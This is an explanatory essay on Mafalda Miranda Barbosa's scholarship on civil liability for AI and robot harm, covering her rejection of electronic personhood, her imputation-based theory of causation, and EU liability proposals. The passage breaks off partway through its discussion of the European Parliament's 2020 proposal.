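# Mafalda Miranda Barbosa on civil liability for AI and robots

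## Who is Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, and what problem does she address?

Mafalda Miranda Barbosa is a professor of civil law at the University of Coimbra in Portugal. Her main subject is civil liability, the duty to compensate another person for harm, and since 2017 she has written about how it applies to harm caused by robots and AI systems. She argues that machines should not become legal persons, that courts should stop treating the link between conduct and harm as physical cause and effect, and that somebody should pay for at least some AI harm even if nobody was careless. She writes in Portuguese and starts from Portuguese law, which belongs to the continental European tradition and borrows heavily from German law.

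### Career and main works

Barbosa took her doctorate at Coimbra under the civil lawyer António Pinto Monteiro. Her thesis, *Do nexo de causalidade ao nexo de imputação* ("From causal link to link of imputation"), was published as a book in 2013, the year she completed it. In it she starts from the complaint that courts decide questions of causation inconsistently and that many claims for compensation fail because the claimant cannot establish the causal link. In short, her remedy is to ask whose sphere of risk the harm falls into. She turned to AI four years after the thesis, and she treats it as a new and difficult case of a problem that she already thought the law handled badly.

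Barbosa turned to this subject on 16 November 2017, at a congress on law and robotics in Coimbra organised by a research group under Pinto Monteiro. Nine months earlier, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider a long-term status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Barbosa argued that this status does not make sense. Her paper appeared with the other congress papers in *Direito e Robótica* (2020).

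Her main book on the subject is *Inteligência Artificial* (2021, second edition 2024), whose subtitle translates as "Between utopia and dystopia, some legal problems". The first of its eight chapters deals with electronic personality and the second with biohacking, meaning the technical enhancement of the human body. The third covers civil liability and takes up more than ninety of the book's roughly 340 pages, far more than any other topic. It opens with the shortcomings of the traditional models of liability, moves on to compensation funds and special forms of strict liability, and then discusses the European proposals one by one. The discussion of the Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive must be new in the second edition, since the first came out a year before the proposal. The remaining chapters cover data protection, disinformation, the use of AI in arbitration, the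 algorithm as judge, and labour law. Barbosa has called the book's treatment of the broader questions "very fragmentary".

Outside AI, she has written a great deal on general civil law. *O Tríptico da Exclusão da Ilicitude* (2023) examines when harmful conduct does not count as unlawful, and her textbook *Lições de Teoria Geral do Direito Civil* (2025), now in its third edition, runs to more than a thousand pages. In 2026 she published *Proteção de Dados e Responsabilidade Civil*, on liability for the misuse of personal data. None of its headings mentions AI, but the chapter on causation connects it with her AI work. That chapter moves from the traditional view to causation "as a link of imputation", so she is now applying the theory of her thesis to data protection as well.

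She was an assistant professor when she gave the 2017 talk. By 2023 she was an associate professor with *agregação*, a qualification beyond the doctorate that opens the way to a full professorship, and still held that post in 2024. *O papel do jurista no século XXI* (2026), a paper for the Lisbon Academy of Sciences, gives her current rank as full professor (*professora catedrática*). The paper argues against replacing judges with algorithms. One of its opening examples is a case in which defence lawyers suspected that the Lisbon Court of Appeal had used AI to help write its ruling, because the ruling cited legislation and case law that do not exist.

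### What a claimant has to prove

Article 483 of the Portuguese Civil Code is the basic rule on liability for harm outside a contract. The claimant must show an act by the defendant, unlawfulness, fault, damage and a causal link. If a driver looks at a phone, runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg, the driving is the act. It is unlawful because it violates the pedestrian's right to bodily integrity, and the driver's inattention is the fault. The hospital bills and lost wages are the damage, and the claimant must show that the driving caused them.

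Portuguese law distinguishes unlawfulness from fault, following a model from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Jhering. In her chapter in Barbosa, Rosenvald and Muniz's *Novos Desafios da Responsabilidade Civil* (2019), Barbosa describes unlawfulness as an objective filter that determines which losses can lead to compensation, however careless the defendant was. Under Article 483, a loss can pass this filter in two ways.

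One is the violation of a right. On the prevailing view, this covers only rights that bind everybody, such as ownership, intellectual property and the personality rights that protect life, body, honour and privacy. A contractual right, which binds only the debtor, is normally excluded.

The other is the breach of a legal rule meant to protect other people's interests. In a volume edited by Barbosa and Muniz, the Lisbon jurist Adelaide Menezes Leitão traces this form to paragraph 823 of the German Civil Code. Barbosa reports that a breach counts only under conditions that the Coimbra jurist Jorge Sinde Monteiro took from German law. The rule must forbid some conduct, and it must aim to protect a particular person or group rather than the public at large. It must also aim to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, arising in the kind of way it did. Barbosa adds abuse of a right as a third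 form of unlawfulness, though other Portuguese scholars do not treat it as a separate one.

The filter leaves some losses uncompensated. Suppose a contractor digs through a power cable and a factory loses a day's production. The cable belongs to the electricity company, so the factory has lost money without any damage to its own property. Unless a protective rule or the doctrine of abuse of right applies, it must bear the loss. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and Barbosa wrote a book about such cable cases in 2005. Harm from AI is often pure economic loss too.

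German and much Portuguese scholarship splits the causal link in two, and Barbosa (2017) defends this split in *Haftungsbegründende Kausalität e haftungsausfüllende Kausalität*. The first link connects the defendant's conduct with the injury to the right and determines whether there is liability at all. The second connects that injury with the resulting losses and determines how much the defendant owes. If somebody destroys a farmer's fence and the cows escape, the first link runs from the conduct to the broken fence and the second from the broken fence to the missing cows. Critics point out that the same test (would this have happened otherwise?) seems to settle both questions. Barbosa replies that in a system built on the violation of rights, one must first establish whether the violation is the defendant's at all, since a death caused by natural forces is not an unlawful act by anyone.

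Strict liability does not require fault. If the driver's brakes fail despite perfect maintenance, nobody has been careless and a claim based on fault would not succeed, but Portuguese road traffic law still makes whoever has effective control of the vehicle liable for the risks it creates. The claimant must still show damage and a link between the damage and the risk. Strict liability is the exception in Portugal and applies only where a statute provides for it. Compensation under it also tends to be capped, so a victim who could prove fault may recover more that way.

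Presumed fault lies between the two, where the law assumes the defendant was careless unless the defendant proves otherwise. This is the normal rule in contract law, and it makes the AI problem much milder there. In his paper for the 2017 congress, Pinto Monteiro argued that a business that uses a robot as a tool to perform a contract is liable for the robot's failures much as it would be for a breakdown of its computers. It chose the means, so it bears the risk unless it can prove that it was not at fault. The pedestrian and the driver have no contract, and Barbosa's question is hard mostly for strangers like them.

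### Why AI makes the proof harder

*IA, riscos e responsabilidade* (Barbosa, 2024) attributes the difficulties to a few features of AI systems, most of which bear on the causal link.

The first difficulty is connectivity. AI systems work in networks, so a connection can fail or an outsider can break in. Barbosa takes two examples from a 2020 European Commission report. Iceland reported a children's smartwatch to the EU's product-safety alert system because strangers could use its location function to reach the child. Germany reported a passenger car whose radio software had security gaps that a third party could use to get into the car's control systems and cause an accident. If a hacker does crash the car, the hacker is the physical cause but may never be found. Whether the radio's maker should also be liable depends on what we expect of radio makers, which physical evidence from the crash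 can't settle. This is probably the least novel of the difficulties, since much the same question arises when a landlord leaves the street door unlocked and a burglar walks in.

Autonomy is a deeper problem, because a system that learns can change how it works during its useful life and make decisions that its original program did not lay down. Barbosa adds that the machine processes signs without access to their meaning, which she thinks makes it prone to distortions. When harm results, it is hard to say that the user was careless.

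Her example in *Direito e Robótica* is an accident with a driverless car. The victim might sue the producer, but a producer's strict liability requires a defect, and the behaviour that caused the crash may be an intrinsic feature of a machine designed to learn rather than a defect. The victim might instead rely on the strict liability for road vehicles, but that depends on who has effective control of the car, and it is unclear whether the owner or the user has it when neither is directing the car. Barbosa wrote that there was no rule of liability without fault for machines other than vehicles.

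Barbosa cites the American scholar F. Patrick Hubbard, who thinks existing doctrines can handle robots, including self-driving cars. She contrasts him with Curtis Karnow, who thinks traditional tort law fails for genuinely autonomous robots because nobody can foresee what they will do. Karnow's point concerns only the more complex machines, so the two disagree less than it seems. Fault can still matter too, since, as Barbosa notes, an owner who neglects a self-driving car's software updates may well be careless.

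AI systems also depend on data, whose quality the programmer and the user may not fully control. Inaccurate data produce bad results, and another AI system may have corrupted the data. In *Proteção de dados e inteligência artificial (também a propósito do ChatGPT)*, Barbosa (2023) gives the example of a bank that knows a would-be customer often searches online for ways to protect oneself in cases of breach of contract. The bank refuses the loan, or grants it at a very high margin. Barbosa uses the case to illustrate discrimination, but it also illustrates the liability problem. The customer might be a law student, or someone else in the household might have made the searches. The data would then have been misinterpreted without any fault in the code. The filter of unlawfulness is also an obstacle to liability, because a customer who pays too much interest has lost only money, like the factory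 with the severed cable. Barbosa could answer that misuse of the data may itself violate a right, because she regards data protection as a personality right.

The number of people involved is another difficulty. Users download applications onto products that other firms made, several businesses cooperate closely in running one system, and users can alter it themselves. Barbosa calls the result an ecosystem, in which one usually cannot tell what really caused the damage. Suppose that the owner of the driverless car did skip an update that would have corrected an error in a supplier's software, and that the carmaker had known of the error for a month. Each contributed something, and each can blame the others, but Article 483 requires the victim to connect the injury with a particular defendant's conduct.

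Evidence from inside the system would help the victim, but opacity can make it hard to obtain. Barbosa distinguishes three kinds of opacity, drawing on the literature and chiefly on the researcher Jenna Burrell. Corporate opacity occurs when companies deliberately keep their algorithms secret to protect their business. Cognitive opacity occurs because most people lack the skill to understand the algorithm or the language it uses, even if they could see it. Technical opacity comes with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, where even the programmers cannot explain how the software reached its decision.

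The refused borrower could face all of them. The bank's supplier declines to hand over the scoring model, citing trade secrets. If a court orders disclosure, the borrower receives a file that a layperson cannot understand and has to pay an expert to read it. The expert may then report that no one, not even the supplier's engineers, can tell how much the searches influenced the refusal. A disclosure order deals with the secrecy and an expert with the lack of skill, but neither can supply an explanation that the engineers do not have, and the borrower still bears the burden of proof.

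## Why does she refuse legal personality to robots and AI systems?

If the victim of a crash cannot tell whose conduct caused it, one solution is to let the victim sue the car, which would be possible if the car were an "electronic person". This idea comes from the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which lists it last among the legal solutions for the Commission to examine (paragraph 59(f)).

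The Parliament was cautious about electronic personality. The five other points in its resolution deal with compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Producers or owners would insure their robots, as car owners do now, and a public register would show which fund covers each robot. Under point (c), a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a fund would have limited liability. The Parliament also stated in the resolution that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. It dropped electronic personality in a 2020 resolution.

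Barbosa replies in her paper "Inteligência artificial, e-persons e direito" ("Artificial intelligence, e-persons and law"), published in *Direito e Robótica*. She notes that people who want legal personality for animals want to protect the animals, whereas the debate about robots is about finding somebody liable. But only a person in law can have a duty to pay, so the proposal still depends on whether a robot can be one. She found two main arguments that it can. The first is that some robots seem more intelligent than some humans whom the law treats as persons, such as infants and people in a coma. The second is that companies are legal persons although they are not human.

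### Dignity and ability

Barbosa thinks the first argument misunderstands why human beings are legal persons. The law recognises a status they already have because of human dignity, which does not depend on intelligence or any other ability. A woman in a coma cannot sign a contract, but she is still a person and still owns her house. A robot has no dignity for the law to recognise, however well it performs.

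She also denies that a robot's autonomy resembles ours. A robot's autonomy is technological, because it rests on what the algorithms in its software make possible, while human autonomy is ethical, because a person can care about others and take them into account. The Parliament agreed with her on this point, since its resolution describes the autonomy of robots as purely technological. If programmers decide that a driverless car should protect a pedestrian rather than its passenger, Barbosa argues that the ethical criterion still belongs to the people behind the machine, though some would say that the car makes an ethical choice when it swerves. She cites the neuroscientist António Damásio for the point that robots lack feelings, and adds that they will always lack a soul.

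These replies do not fit together easily. If abilities are irrelevant to whether a patient in a coma is a person, it seems odd to count a robot's lack of feelings and ethical judgement against it. Barbosa probably means that dignity belongs to every member of a kind of being that can act ethically, even to members who cannot. But a sceptic will ask why the kind should matter more than the individual, and her argument then has to rely on the soul. Without the soul, one can still say that present robots feel nothing and so have no dignity, but this is weaker than Barbosa's "always" because it covers only present robots.

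The argument about dignity matters little for liability, because the Parliament had not claimed that robots have dignity. Barbosa herself quotes the jurist Nathalie Nevejans, who pointed out in a 2016 study for the Parliament that the draft resolution did not link a robot's personality to consciousness. Its aim was purely operational. Barbosa can therefore use the argument about dignity to answer people who think robots deserve personality, but she needs a different one for people who merely find it useful.

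### The analogy with companies

That argument starts from a nineteenth-century German dispute about what a company is. Friedrich Carl von Savigny held that only human beings are truly subjects of rights, and that the law treats a company as if it were such a subject to serve some purpose. Otto von Gierke thought a company is a real organism, distinct from its members. Barbosa regards companies as creations of the law with no will of their own, but based on something that already exists in social life. People have organised around a purpose, and the law gives legal personality to what they have formed because this helps them pursue their shared interests.

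If a village football club had no legal personality, its two hundred members would own its pitch jointly, and ownership would have to be sorted out again whenever someone left. Legal personality lets the club own the pitch itself, for the benefit of its members.

Barbosa finds no one who would benefit from giving robots legal personality except people who want to escape responsibility, and she thinks that serving their interest would contradict the meaning of law. It would not help victims, because a robot owns nothing and could not pay them even if a court ordered it to. Someone behind the machine would have to provide the money, and it is simpler to make that person liable.

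An atheist who sees legal personality as a purely technical device could accept every step of this argument, since it doesn't depend on belief in a soul. The argument does assume that the law should not let people escape responsibility for the machines they use, a value judgement that not everybody will share. Barbosa cites the legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller, who thinks that the treatment of robots depends on a society's deeper values and that a utilitarian could well accept robots as legal persons. A utilitarian would presumably care more about whether victims are compensated and accidents become rarer than about who is held liable.

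### Uploaded minds

Barbosa says her answer makes sense only for the technology we know, so she turns to the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Ray Kurzweil forecast machines that feel emotions and, for the 2030s or 2040s, a "version 3.0" human who could change bodies at will. Others imagine scanning a brain in detail and running the mind as software, perhaps in a robot body. Barbosa concedes that if such technologies exist, it may make sense to ask whether a robot is a person or is itself liable.

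Barbosa argues that the law should prevent people from putting a human mind into a computer. She follows the Coimbra legal philosopher António Castanheira Neves, who holds that rules that merely keep order are not yet law, because law also needs an ethical foundation in the dignity of the person. In her view, putting a mind into a computer turns a human being into a thing, since a person is a unity of body, mind, spirit and soul. She writes that the soul may survive the body and await resurrection, but that this lies beyond the sphere of law. She compares such practices with human cloning and lobotomy, which the law already prohibits. She does not want to stop AI research altogether, and suggests a statute to regulate it.

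This is the weakest part of the paper, because a prohibition does not tell a court what to do with an uploaded mind that was made illegally. If a laboratory illegally cloned a human being, the child would surely be a person on Barbosa's own view of dignity. She would have to say that the uploaded mind is different because it has no human body, but someone who had just lost their body might not find this convincing.

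### What the 2024 address adds

Barbosa (2024) returned to the subject before the Lisbon Academy of Sciences in *Direitos da pessoa "digital" ou direitos na época digital?* ("Rights of the 'digital' person or rights in the digital age?"). Long passages repeat the earlier paper, but she also explains why people find the comparison between humans and machines attractive.

Barbosa explains her refusal through the history of the idea of a person. Early Christian theologians had to make sense of one God in three persons, and came to understand a person through relations with others. Descartes and the Enlightenment then put reason and consciousness at the centre, and people came to think of intelligence as processing information, which a computer can do better than we can. Nineteenth-century German jurists similarly reduced legal personality to the bare capacity to have rights and duties, which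 a statute can confer on anything. Barbosa thinks the older, relational idea still holds for people without religious faith because Western culture inherited it, but this origin gives a non-believer little reason to think the idea true.

She also responds to the objection from neuroscience that human freedom may not differ much from a program if brain processes settle our decisions before we are aware of them. In a 1983 experiment, Benjamin Libet asked people to make a simple movement and report when they had decided to make it. The relevant brain activity began before the moment they reported. Barbosa relies on Joaquim Braga's reply that the participants did not have to choose between different actions and could have decided to move at another time. She adds that people with the same genes and surroundings lead different lives, and notes that determinism would undermine human responsibility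 too. The dispute matters less for compensation than it seems, because strict liability does not require that anyone could have acted otherwise.

She now doubts that mind uploading is possible, because she does not think a mind can be separated from its body. She is more worried about devices that connect brains with computers. She lists rights to decide freely about using them, to keep one's brain data private, to be safe from manipulation of one's mental activity, and to remain the same person. She thinks the general right of personality in civil law already contains all four.

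### A limited status with money behind it

One can defend a legal status for machines without claiming that they are like people. Gunther Teubner, in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), rejects full personality and proposes a separate status for each of three risks. Software agents that make their own decisions would have limited personality, close cooperation between people and software would be treated as an association of human and machine, and networks of interacting computer systems would be covered by a pool of shared risk. Schirmer (2019), in *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, proposes partial legal capacity, halfway between an object and a person. Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010) thought that extending existing law worked well enough for the time being, but that limited personality with strict liability would probably be a good way to close the accountability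 gap sooner or later.

A limited status could work quite well when combined with the insurance and funds on the Parliament's list. In the earlier example of the driverless car, the owner, software supplier and maker can each blame the others. With limited status, the victim could sue the car, look up its number in the register and collect from the insurer or the fund, which could then argue with the three of them about who should reimburse it. Money would be available for the claim because nobody may put the car on the road without cover. This largely answers the objection about assets, since a new company also has no money until somebody pays in the capital.

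Barbosa accepts that a fund may step in when other sources of compensation fail, but she thinks a fund that pays first would remove responsibility from the solution, and with it the law itself. Her worry is understandable, because if every maker pays the same fee and the fund pays every victim, a careless maker fares no worse than a careful one. A fund that recovers its money from whoever was at fault would largely avoid this, but the limited liability in point (c) would restrict what it could recover. She also finds it incongruous that the Parliament proposed electronic persons in the same paragraph as funds to which makers and owners contribute. The two proposals fit together, because the fund would supply the assets that the electronic person lacks, though she is right that humans would still be paying.

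One objection is that making a robot liable would shield the humans behind it. Teubner replies that limited companies shield people too. Barbosa answers that a company shields people from its debts. Someone who injures another person while acting for a company remains personally liable, and the company's assets are an extra guarantee for the victim. A company can also pay its debts from its own assets, but an algorithm has no assets.

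She is right about the individual who acted, but a robot's owner often resembles a shareholder more than a driver. If a bus driver negligently runs somebody over, the driver and the bus company may both have to pay, while the shareholders lose at most what they invested, even though the claim is for an injury and not an unpaid bill. Under fault liability, an owner who maintained a cleaning robot perfectly and installed every update currently owes nothing to a passer-by it injures. In that case, electronic personality would give the victim an additional defendant.

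A better objection is that the law can achieve the same thing without creating a new legal person. A statute could make the owner strictly liable and require insurance, and the victim would again have a single defendant with money. Nevejans reached roughly this conclusion in her study, recommending insurance, perhaps with a fund, as far more effective for victims. Barbosa left the passage in a footnote, though it may be the strongest point in the paper. The objection still leaves open which person should be liable, a question Barbosa answers with her theory of imputation.

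Pinto Monteiro, her former supervisor, wrote in his paper in *Direito e Robótica* that for now he had no answer on electronic personality, because he did not know how autonomous robots already were or would soon become. Like her, he noted that robots have no assets, and he asked who would have to set up a fund.

Pinto Monteiro also mentions, in a footnote, a possible use for electronic personality that Barbosa does not discuss. Article 800 of the Civil Code makes a debtor liable for the acts of persons whom the debtor uses to perform a contract. A robot is not a person, so the article could cover it only by a very generous analogy. He remarks that electronic personality might help here, in which case it would extend a human being's liability rather than end it.

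The gain is doubtful, however. Article 800 treats the helper's acts as if the debtor had performed them, so the debtor is normally liable only if the helper was at fault, and a robot cannot be at fault. On Pinto Monteiro's reading, the debtor and creditor may also agree in advance to exclude the debtor's liability for independent helpers, even for their intentional or grossly negligent acts, within the limits of public policy. A firm could then argue that its highly autonomous robot is an independent helper and exclude liability for it by contract. Barbosa feared this kind of escape from liability. Pinto Monteiro also preferred leaving a gap in the legislation to passing a bad law.

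## How does she decide who is liable when an AI system causes harm?

Since a robot has no money, a person or company has to pay, and Barbosa first considers whether existing Portuguese law makes one liable. She thinks it often does, but that it leaves the victim without compensation when the system goes wrong even though everyone was careful, and she wants new legislation to cover those cases. Her theory of imputation deals with a separate problem, the link between a person and the harm.

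### How far the Civil Code reaches

Barbosa applies the Code to two examples. *Robots advisors e responsabilidade civil* (Barbosa, 2020) covers robo-advisers, online platforms that use information about clients' finances and aims to recommend investments or make them automatically. *E quando o algoritmo erra?* ("And when the algorithm errs?") (Barbosa, 2021) is about who is liable if a government closed businesses, or failed to act, because a computer model wrongly predicted the spread of Covid-19. Victims in both examples may lose only money, but the client of a robo-adviser has a contract with a regulated firm, while the owner of a closed restaurant has no contract with the people who built the model.

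Suppose a bank's robo-adviser puts a retired teacher's savings into risky bonds and the teacher loses money. This is a pure economic loss, which normally does not meet the requirement of unlawfulness. But the Portuguese Securities Code obliges firms to inform investors and look after their interests. Barbosa treats its provisions as rules that protect a particular group against a particular kind of risk, so the loss meets the requirement. Article 304-A of the code also presumes the firm's fault if the harm arises in a contractual relationship or the firm broke a duty to inform.

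Under guidelines from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, a careful firm tests its algorithms regularly, checks the client's questionnaire for contradictory answers, and has procedures for suspending the advice if an error could make it unsuitable. Barbosa treats the guidelines as spelling out duties the firm already has, so a bank that skipped the tests will usually have to compensate the teacher.

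A system that learns from its surroundings can be wrong about what suits a client even when its algorithm contains no error and its data is complete. If the bank did everything right, it can rebut the presumption of fault, and the teacher bears the loss.

Article 493 of the Civil Code has the same weakness. It presumes the fault of anyone who has charge of a thing and a duty to watch over it, and of anyone who carries on a dangerous activity. A robot's user could come under either rule. Under the first, the user avoids liability by proving that they were not at fault or that the harm would have happened anyway. Under the second, they must prove that they took every precaution the circumstances required. The article therefore helps victims when nobody knows how careful the user was, but not when the user can prove they were careful. Barbosa also doubts that running a program that forecasts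 an epidemic is a dangerous activity.

Article 500 looks more promising, because it makes a person who assigns a task to someone else liable for the harm that person causes while performing it. If a nurse carelessly injures a patient, the hospital has to pay even if it chose and supervised the nurse well. But the hospital is liable only if the nurse is too, which normally requires fault, and a robot cannot be at fault. A hospital that replaces the nurse with a robot could therefore escape liability for the same mistake.

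Some scholars therefore want a new rule that treats machines like human helpers. Barbosa sees many difficulties in this. Like Pinto Monteiro, she prefers to treat a machine used to perform a contract as the debtor's tool. Since the debtor can still rebut the presumption of fault, she proposes liability without fault here too.

The Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo proposes a different solution, a digital *peculium* for robots, based on Roman law. A Roman master could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, and people with claims arising from the slave's acts could sue the master up to its value. Barbosa does not much mind the cap, since strict liability usually has one. But a *peculium* would not make a robot capable of fault, so a statute would have to make the robot's user liable for the risk, which is ordinary strict liability.

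Existing strict liability rules cover little of this. Article 503, the rule for vehicles, does not help someone who has lost savings, and Barbosa had already asked who has effective control of a driverless car. A 1989 decree-law makes producers strictly liable for defective products. She agrees with the jurist João Calvão da Silva that standard software is a product, though an algorithm written for a single use may be a service. However, the decree-law covers only death, personal injury and damage to goods for private use, so the teacher and the restaurant owner get nothing from it.

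A victim with a broken leg would still have to prove a defect, which is hard if the machine behaved as learning machines normally do. Manuel Felício, a Portuguese jurist who writes on automated vehicles, asks whether producers should answer for errors that are rare but inevitable whatever the state of the art. Barbosa quotes his question and answers part of it. Producers can normally defend themselves by showing that science could not have detected the defect when they put the product on the market. Barbosa thinks this defence should fail for software that learns without supervision, because its maker could foresee that it would behave unpredictably. An expert group advising the European Commission wanted to exclude the defence in such cases, but she thinks existing law, properly read, already does so. Her argument is good, but it only removes a defence, so the victim must still prove a defect.

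For the remaining cases, she wants a statute that makes the operator strictly liable. The operator, a term she takes from the same expert group, is the person who controls the risk of using the system and benefits from it. This can include a company that runs the system in the background by defining its features and providing support. She limits the proposal to especially dangerous systems and doubts that it suits systems that benefit everyone equally, such as an algorithm that maps roads for driverless cars.

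The Covid-19 model falls outside these limits because it is not especially dangerous and serves the whole population. She therefore gives a rather modest answer to the question in her title. The restaurant owner would have to show that a programmer carelessly entered the wrong mathematical model, or perhaps that the contract between the developer and the government also protected third parties.

Between the two articles, she also became more cautious about making producers liable for pure economic loss. She wanted this in 2020, but in 2021 she would accept it only if the law limited claims in some other way. The pandemic probably explains the change, since one wrong forecast could close every restaurant in a country, and she feared what she calls hyper-liability.

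### The imputation test

Even if a statute makes the operator strictly liable, the victim must connect the harm to the operator's risk. In *IA, riscos e responsabilidade*, Barbosa tests this connection by asking whose sphere of risk or responsibility the harm belongs to. This replaces the traditional test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct and whether conduct of that kind makes such harm likely.

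Under strict liability, the legislature defines this sphere in advance, and anyone who programs or uses the system takes on its risk. Under fault liability, the sphere arises when somebody breaches a duty of care and so increases the risk to others. Barbosa distinguishes two meanings of responsibility, using the English terms "role responsibility" and "liability". A lifeguard has role responsibility for a beach, and if the lifeguard falls asleep, this becomes liability for what happens. She thinks the duties in the EU's AI Act can work in the same way for the makers and users of AI systems.

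She then determines which harms fall within the sphere. If somebody breached a duty, the sphere contains harms of the kind that the duty was meant to prevent, if compliance could have prevented them. A nursing home that never teaches its staff to stop a lifting robot is liable for a crushed hand but not for a leak of medical records. Under strict liability, the sphere contains every harm that the algorithm could cause, provided that the harm realises the risk for which the legislature imposed liability. An injury to a cyclist hit by a delivery robot realises such a risk, but an injury to somebody who trips over the same robot while it is switched off in a corridor does not, because any large box could have caused it.

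Some circumstances exclude imputation at this point. In the Covid-19 article, Barbosa gives the example of a doctor who treats a dying patient with a medicine that is not fully safe, because nothing else could save the patient. The medicine adds its own danger, but the doctor has reduced the overall risk, so harm from the treatment does not count as the doctor's unlawful act.

If nothing excludes imputation, the court compares the defendant's sphere with others, including the ordinary risks of life. For example, if a health authority told somebody to go to work although it knew of an infection there, and the person fell ill, Barbosa would hold the authority liable if the disease was still rare. She would not if people were catching it everywhere, because the advice then only determined where the person was when they caught it. The victim's own conduct can reduce or exclude compensation only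 if it was free, and a patient who gets worse by following an authority's wrong instructions has not acted freely in this sense. The victim's earlier poor health doesn't relieve the authority of liability either.

### Why not ordinary causation?

Under the but-for test, a defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when two people independently light fires and either fire alone would have burned down the house, because each person can say that the house would have burned anyway. The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") corrects this by treating conduct as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. One fire, dry timber and a strong wind are enough to burn down the house, but the timber and wind are not enough without the fire. The same is true of the other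 fire, so both people caused the damage.

Barbosa covers both tests in half a sentence in her discussion of AI and refers to her thesis for the general argument. She says that showing what an algorithm did is a factual difficulty, caused by secrecy and technical opacity, that neither test can solve. This seems right, because the NESS test can help a court decide a case involving two fires, but not if nobody knows whether there was a second one.

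Her own test still requires a court to imagine what might have happened if the defendant had complied with a duty, so that it can decide which harms the duty could have prevented. But the victim only has to show that compliance could have prevented this kind of injury, not that it would have prevented this particular one. That is much easier to prove, and it probably accounts for most of the practical benefit of her theory.

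She also rejects judgements of probability, and uses a German case from 1922 to explain why. A policeman shot a man, who caught influenza in hospital during an epidemic and died. The appeal court refused to connect the death with the shot, because the risk of infection was as high outside the hospital as inside. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held the policeman responsible. As Barbosa reconstructs the reasoning, it was normal and likely that somebody who had to go to hospital during an epidemic would catch the disease. She thinks this makes no sense, because the policeman then becomes liable precisely when the victim could have caught influenza anywhere. She prefers the appeal court's result and bases it on the ordinary risks of life.

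Her criticism is convincing, but comparing the risk inside and outside the hospital is also a judgement about probabilities. She rejects only the question of how likely the harm was after the shot. She still needs to know whether the shot made the harm more likely than it already was, and for an AI system this may be just as hard to find out.

### An invented case: the care robot

Suppose a nursing home uses a robot to lift its residents out of bed, and the robot grips a resident, Mrs Alves, too hard and breaks her arm. Three parties were careless. The company that wrote the robot's program never tested the grip on frail people. A second company supplied an update without checking that it worked with the robot's sensors. The nursing home, which manages the data the robot collects about residents, left obviously wrong body weights in the records. Experts agree that one of these mistakes caused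 the injury, but they cannot tell which.

Under the but-for test, Mrs Alves has to show that her arm would not have been broken if the developer had tested the grip. She cannot, because the update or the data may have been the cause, in which case testing the grip would have made no difference. Her claims against the update company and the home fail for the same reason. If the three causes are equally likely, estimating probabilities does not help her, because there is only a one-in-three chance that any given defendant injured her. She loses every claim, although everybody agrees that one of the three broke her arm.

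Lawyers call this uncertain alternative causation. *Causalidade alternativa incerta e responsabilidade ambiental* (Barbosa, 2023) also takes up the problem for environmental harm. For AI, Barbosa departs from the traditional view and argues for joint liability. Her example is harm that may come from the initial programming, later updates or the data the system collected. Each defendant in the invented case has breached a duty that could have prevented such an injury, so the injury falls within all three spheres. Mrs Alves can demand the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. If a statute had made all three strictly liable, she would not have to show that they were careless.

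A defendant avoids liability by proving that the harm did not arise from the risk it was responsible for or from a breach of its duties. The update company might produce a record showing that the robot was offline all week and never installed the update. Barbosa likes this result because it places the burden of the system's opacity on those who control it. It also discourages corporate secrecy, since a company that withholds its records cannot use them in its defence.

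One objection is that two of the three defendants did not break Mrs Alves's arm but may have to pay for it. Barbosa could answer that all three carelessly exposed her to this danger, so it is fairer for them to bear the loss than for her to bear it. That answer is persuasive in this case, but less so under strict liability, where the update company may have done nothing wrong. If the developer and the home are bankrupt, the update company pays everything. It may also be unable to prove its innocence, because technical opacity affects defendants too. A court could instead make each defendant pay a third, but Mrs Alves would then lose two thirds of her compensation if two of them were bankrupt.

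Insurance would make joint liability easier to bear. Filipe Albuquerque Matos (2021), who also wrote the chapter on harm to third parties in *Direito e Robótica*, links robots' potential to cause harm to compulsory insurance and registration. The Portuguese lawyer André Torres (2024), in *Análise da Resolução do Parlamento Europeu, de 20 de Outubro de 2020*, likewise favours strict liability supported by insurance and a guarantee fund. Barbosa also welcomes compulsory insurance. It does not replace her test, because a liability insurer pays only if its client is liable. But with insurance, an innocent update company held jointly liable would lose some money in higher premiums rather than its whole business.

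Now suppose that a hacker made the robot break the arm, using a password that the nursing home had never changed. The but-for test works here, since the injury required both the hacker and the home's carelessness, but it doesn't settle whether the home should be liable for someone else's deliberate act. To decide this, Barbosa asks whether the home neglected a duty that exists to prevent such an act. Changing the password is such a duty, so the home and the hacker are jointly liable, and in practice the home will probably pay because nobody can find the hacker. Forgetting to oil the robot's wheels would also be careless, but that carelessness would be unrelated to hacking. Several companies that depend on one another may also share a sphere of risk as a "technological unit", though she warns courts to be particularly careful about assuming this.

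A nurse saw what happened to Mrs Alves. If the staff had instead found her on the floor with the robot beside her bed, comparing spheres of risk could not have settled whether she had simply fallen. A reliable record of the robot's movements would then have helped her more than a better theory of causation. Barbosa concedes that even under strict liability it will be difficult to prove that the algorithm played any part in the injury.

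## What does she think of the EU's and Brazil's liability rules for AI?

A statute can make such proof easier, for example by requiring machines to keep records or by shifting the burden of proof. In *IA, riscos e responsabilidade*, Barbosa reviews the rules that the EU and Brazil have adopted or proposed. She comes closest to agreeing with the oldest, a regulation that the European Parliament proposed in October 2020, which never became law.

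### The Parliament's 2020 proposal

The Parliament wanted to make the operator liable, using "operator" in the same broad sense as Barbosa. The operator of a high-risk system would have to pay however careful it had been, and could not argue in its defence that the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure, such as an earthquake, would release it. A system counted as high-risk if it could harm people at random, beyond what one could reasonably expect, and an annex to the regulation listed it.

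For every other system, the operator would be liable for fault, which the law would presume. The operator could rebut the presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and kept the software up to date. It could also show that someone had switched the system on without the operator's knowledge, despite reasonable precautions.

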